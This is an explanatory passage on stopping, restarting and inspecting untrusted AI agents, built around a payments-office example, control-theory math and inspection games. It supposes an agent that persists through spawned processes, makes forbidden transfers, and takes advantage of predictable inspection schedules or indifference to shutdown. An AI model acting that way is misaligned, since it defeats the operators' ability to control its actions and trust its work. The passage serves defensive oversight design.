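Stopping an agent does not recall a payment instruction that another system has already accepted. Gulf News points out that the business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete, or still possible to stop. Preventing further changes to customer records also does not correct the changes an agent has already made. Operators who see no activity on a dashboard may therefore think the problem is over while other services are still processing earlier instructions.

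The agent itself may also be hard to stop completely. It is usually a program on one computer that repeatedly calls a model on another, and it may have started other programs or scheduled tasks. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

The NCSC says that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous activity immediately. Turner reports that this may require more than ending the agent's process. Operators may also have to cut the agent's connection to the servers that run the model, so that it cannot plan new steps, and restrict its network access, so that it cannot send instructions to other systems.

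NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is voluntary guidance, primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends that they build ways to rapidly "block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity. In the payments office, blocking could mean refusing one transfer, containing could mean leaving the agent running without access to the bank, and terminating would mean ending its processes. Containment preserves the agent's unfinished work, which the clerk may need to work out what it was doing, but it works only if the agent has no other way out.

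NIST, NSA and CISA also ask organisations to map and restrict the ways an agent's activity could persist, especially through copies of the model and in places where it could run unmonitored. In an office, this map should include every service that can keep acting on the agent's earlier instructions. The company can then list whom to call and what to cancel, and practise using the list in drills, which the agencies also recommend.

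Stopping a system can be dangerous when the system is holding something in place. Perez describes a freight train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. With no engine running to supply air, the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town. The derailment and fire killed 47 people.

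A payment agent might renew a temporary hold on doubtful transfers every hour. If a clerk stops the agent, the holds expire and the bank sends the money. The company should therefore list everything the agent actively maintains and arrange for each item to stay safe without it. The bank could, for example, keep a transfer on hold until a person releases it.

### Conditions for starting again

Restarting an agent too early can bring the original problem back. The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies want operators to check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that, under the guidance, training, tests and deployments should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

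Perez notes that the US regulator grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, on preliminary evidence and before any finding about the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. Each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had made specified corrections, and the return also involved new training and recertification. The regulator could stop flights quickly because it had not committed to restarting them at a particular time.

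The payments office should treat its own stops the same way. The clerk can freeze the agent on a suspicion, but before restarting it, someone should compare the bank's record of pending and completed transfers with the approved invoices. They can also consult the agent's own log, but should not treat it as decisive. The person who approves the restart also needs to know what caused the stop, or at least which new limit would prevent the same harm.

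### Two stable controllers that fail together

Each handoff can be harmless, and a series of them can still cause a failure. Control engineers have a standard mathematical example. It has two quantities, *x* and *y*, which measure how far a machine is from its target, and both should return to zero. Two controllers are available:

A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1]

A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]

The semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Under *A*₁, *x* changes at the rate −*x* + 10*y*, and *y* changes at the rate −100*x* − *y*. Under *A*₂, the rates are −*x* + 100*y* and −10*x* − *y*.

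Each controller is stable alone, because both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The −1 means that the distance from the target shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−*t*), and the 31.6 means the state circles the target about five times a second as it approaches.

On a graph with *x* across and *y* up, both controllers produce clockwise spirals. The spiral for *A*₁ is about three times as tall as it is wide, while the one for *A*₂ is about three times as wide as it is tall.

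Now suppose a supervisor uses *A*₂ when *x* and *y* have the same sign, which is quadrants one and three of the graph, and *A*₁ in quadrants two and four. If the state starts at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, *A*₂ carries it outwards to about *x* = 3 and *y* = 0. Then *A*₁ takes over and carries it to about *x* = 0 and *y* = −9. Each quarter-turn takes about 0.05 seconds and multiplies the distance by

√10 · e^(−0.05) ≈ 3.0

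After one second, the distance is about four billion times its initial value. If the supervisor used the same controllers in the opposite quadrants, the distance would shrink by more than two thirds in each quarter-turn. An engineer who tested each controller separately would see no difference between the two arrangements.

### Dwell time

One remedy is a dwell time, the least time a system must stay in one mode before it may switch to another. In the example, the distance from the target after *t* seconds under either controller is at most √10 · *e*^(−*t*) times the distance at the start. If the controller stays in charge for *τ* seconds, the distance has certainly shrunk when

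√10 · e^(−τ) < 1, which means τ > ln √10 ≈ 1.15

Each stay leaves at most 99.1 per cent of the earlier distance with a dwell time of 1.16 seconds, and at most 43 per cent with two seconds. The distance can still grow to about three times its earlier value during a stay, so the machine needs room for this growth.

A strict minimum can be inconvenient if a system occasionally needs two quick switches. In *Stability of switched systems with average dwell-time* (1999), Hespanha and Morse showed that an average is enough. Their condition limits the number of switches *N* in any period of length *T*:

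N ≤ N₀ + T / τₐ

Here *N*₀ allows a few quick switches, and *τ*ₐ is the average time between switches over the long run. The system still settles if *τ*ₐ is long enough. In the example, *τ*ₐ also has to exceed 1.15 seconds, and each extra quick switch can multiply the distance by at most √10 before the decay shrinks it again.

A dwell time should not delay an emergency takeover. If the car in the earlier braking example is about to leave its recoverable states, the fallback cannot wait another second for its turn. The designer can let the fallback take over at any moment and apply the minimum only to the return. The main controller's turn may then be very short, so the fallback's turn has to make up for both switches. In the two-controller example, this requires

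√10 · √10 · e^(−τ) < 1, which means τ > ln 10 ≈ 2.30

The fallback therefore has to stay in control for about 2.31 seconds, twice the original dwell time. If the main controller is untrusted, the timer has to run outside it. The proof must also cover every moment when a takeover could happen, because the untrusted controller's commands affect the timing.

Nobody has equations like these for an office, and the 1.16-second figure doesn't apply there, but the same general problem can arise. Suppose the payment agent and an ordinary program each need 15 minutes to prepare a batch, and each starts from the beginning when it takes over. If control changes every 10 minutes, neither finishes a batch, although either would if left alone. Each turn should be long enough to complete a piece of work and check it.

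### Bumpless transfer

A single handoff can also cause a jolt. Many industrial controllers calculate their output from the current error and a running total of past errors:

u = K · e + I

The controller's output is *u* = *Ke* + *I*, where *e* is the current error, *K* sets how strongly the controller responds to it, and *I* comes from the running total of the error. Suppose a person has set a valve to 60 per cent by hand while the automatic controller is idle, with *K* = 2, *e* = 3 and an old value of *I* = 14. If the controller takes over now, it sets the valve to 2 × 3 + 14 = 20 per cent, and the flow drops suddenly.

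Bumpless transfer avoids this by setting the new controller's memory before the switch so that its output matches the current output. Here *I* has to be 60 − 2 × 3 = 54, so the controller starts at 60 per cent and then adjusts the valve gradually. Dwell time prevents growth over many switches, which can occur even if each switch is smooth.

The new controller should read the valve's position from the valve itself. If it relies on a reading from an untrusted controller, a false reading can cause the jolt that the method is supposed to prevent. In the payments office, the clerk or fallback should likewise start from the bank's list of pending transfers.

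A smooth start is also wrong if the current output is dangerous. If an untrusted controller is accelerating a vehicle towards a wall, the fallback should start by braking as hard as is safe, even though the passengers will feel it, rather than by matching the controller's command. Bumpless transfer is for routine handoffs, and the decision logic has to distinguish these from emergencies.

### How often to check

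Between handoffs, the clerk may check only some of the agent's work. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one side chooses when to inspect and the other chooses whether to follow the rules.

Suppose the agent gains *g* from a forbidden transfer that nobody inspects and loses *L* from one that the clerk inspects. Following the rules is worth 0. If the clerk inspects each transfer with probability *p*, breaking the rules is worth

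(1 − p) · g − p · L

This is less than 0 when

p > g / (g + L)

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 8, the threshold is 2 ÷ 10, so the clerk has to inspect more than 20 per cent of transfers. A random sample of 5 per cent, as in the earlier example, would detect most long series of frauds, but it would not deter this agent, because a single forbidden transfer would be worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.5. The loss would have to exceed 38 for a 5 per cent sample to deter it.

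The calculation assumes that every inspection finds the violation. If an inspection finds it with probability *d*, and a missed violation still brings the gain, then *p* · *d* must exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 20 per cent, a clerk who detects half of the forbidden transfers they inspect must inspect more than 40 per cent of all transfers. If the clerk reads only one transfer in ten before approving it, even requiring approval for every transfer catches at most 10 per cent of violations, which is below the threshold.

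The schedule also has to be unpredictable. If the clerk inspects every fourth transfer, the average inspection rate is 25 per cent, which is above the threshold. But an agent that knows the schedule knows which transfers won't be inspected, so it has no reason to follow the rules on those. The bank should therefore decide at random whether to inspect each transfer, and only after the agent has committed to it. Nothing the agent can observe, such as a longer processing time or the clerk's holidays, should reveal the decision beforehand.

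A company may be tempted to inspect less when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose an inspection costs 1 and finding a forbidden transfer saves 50. If the company decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile, it will inspect only when it thinks at least 2 per cent of transfers are forbidden. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the agent makes a forbidden transfer 2 per cent of the time and the company inspects 20 per cent of transfers. Raising the agent's loss when caught from 8 to 18 halves the inspections to 10 per cent but does not change the rate of forbidden transfers.

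The company does better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it credibly announces that it will inspect 21 per cent of transfers, the agent always does better by following the rules. Most inspections will then find nothing, but the company has to continue them anyway.

### When penalties have no effect

For an untrusted agent, nobody knows *g* or *L*. The company can stop paying a dishonest employee or report a fraudster to the police, but nobody knows what an AI agent would count as a loss. The agent might not care about being switched off, particularly if its developers succeeded in making it indifferent to shutdown. It would then have one less reason to resist the clerk, but threatening to shut it down would not deter it. If *L* is 0, the threshold is *g* ÷ *g*, or 100 per cent, and no sample of the agent's work is large enough to deter it.

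Inspections can still find violations, but they no longer limit how many the agent attempts. If the clerk inspects a random 20 per cent of transfers, an agent that makes only forbidden ones will complete four on average before the first inspection. The chance that the first 20 all go through is about 1 per cent, which at 500 euros each would cost 10,000 euros.

The company therefore needs to limit the harm the agent can do between checks. The bank could cap each transfer at 500 euros and, after every ten, refuse any more until the clerk has compared all ten with the orders and delivery records. The agent could then send at most 5,000 euros between checks, even if it doesn't care about the consequences. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but interrupt the clerk more often, so the company has to base the limit on how much it can afford to lose and how often the clerk can check carefully.
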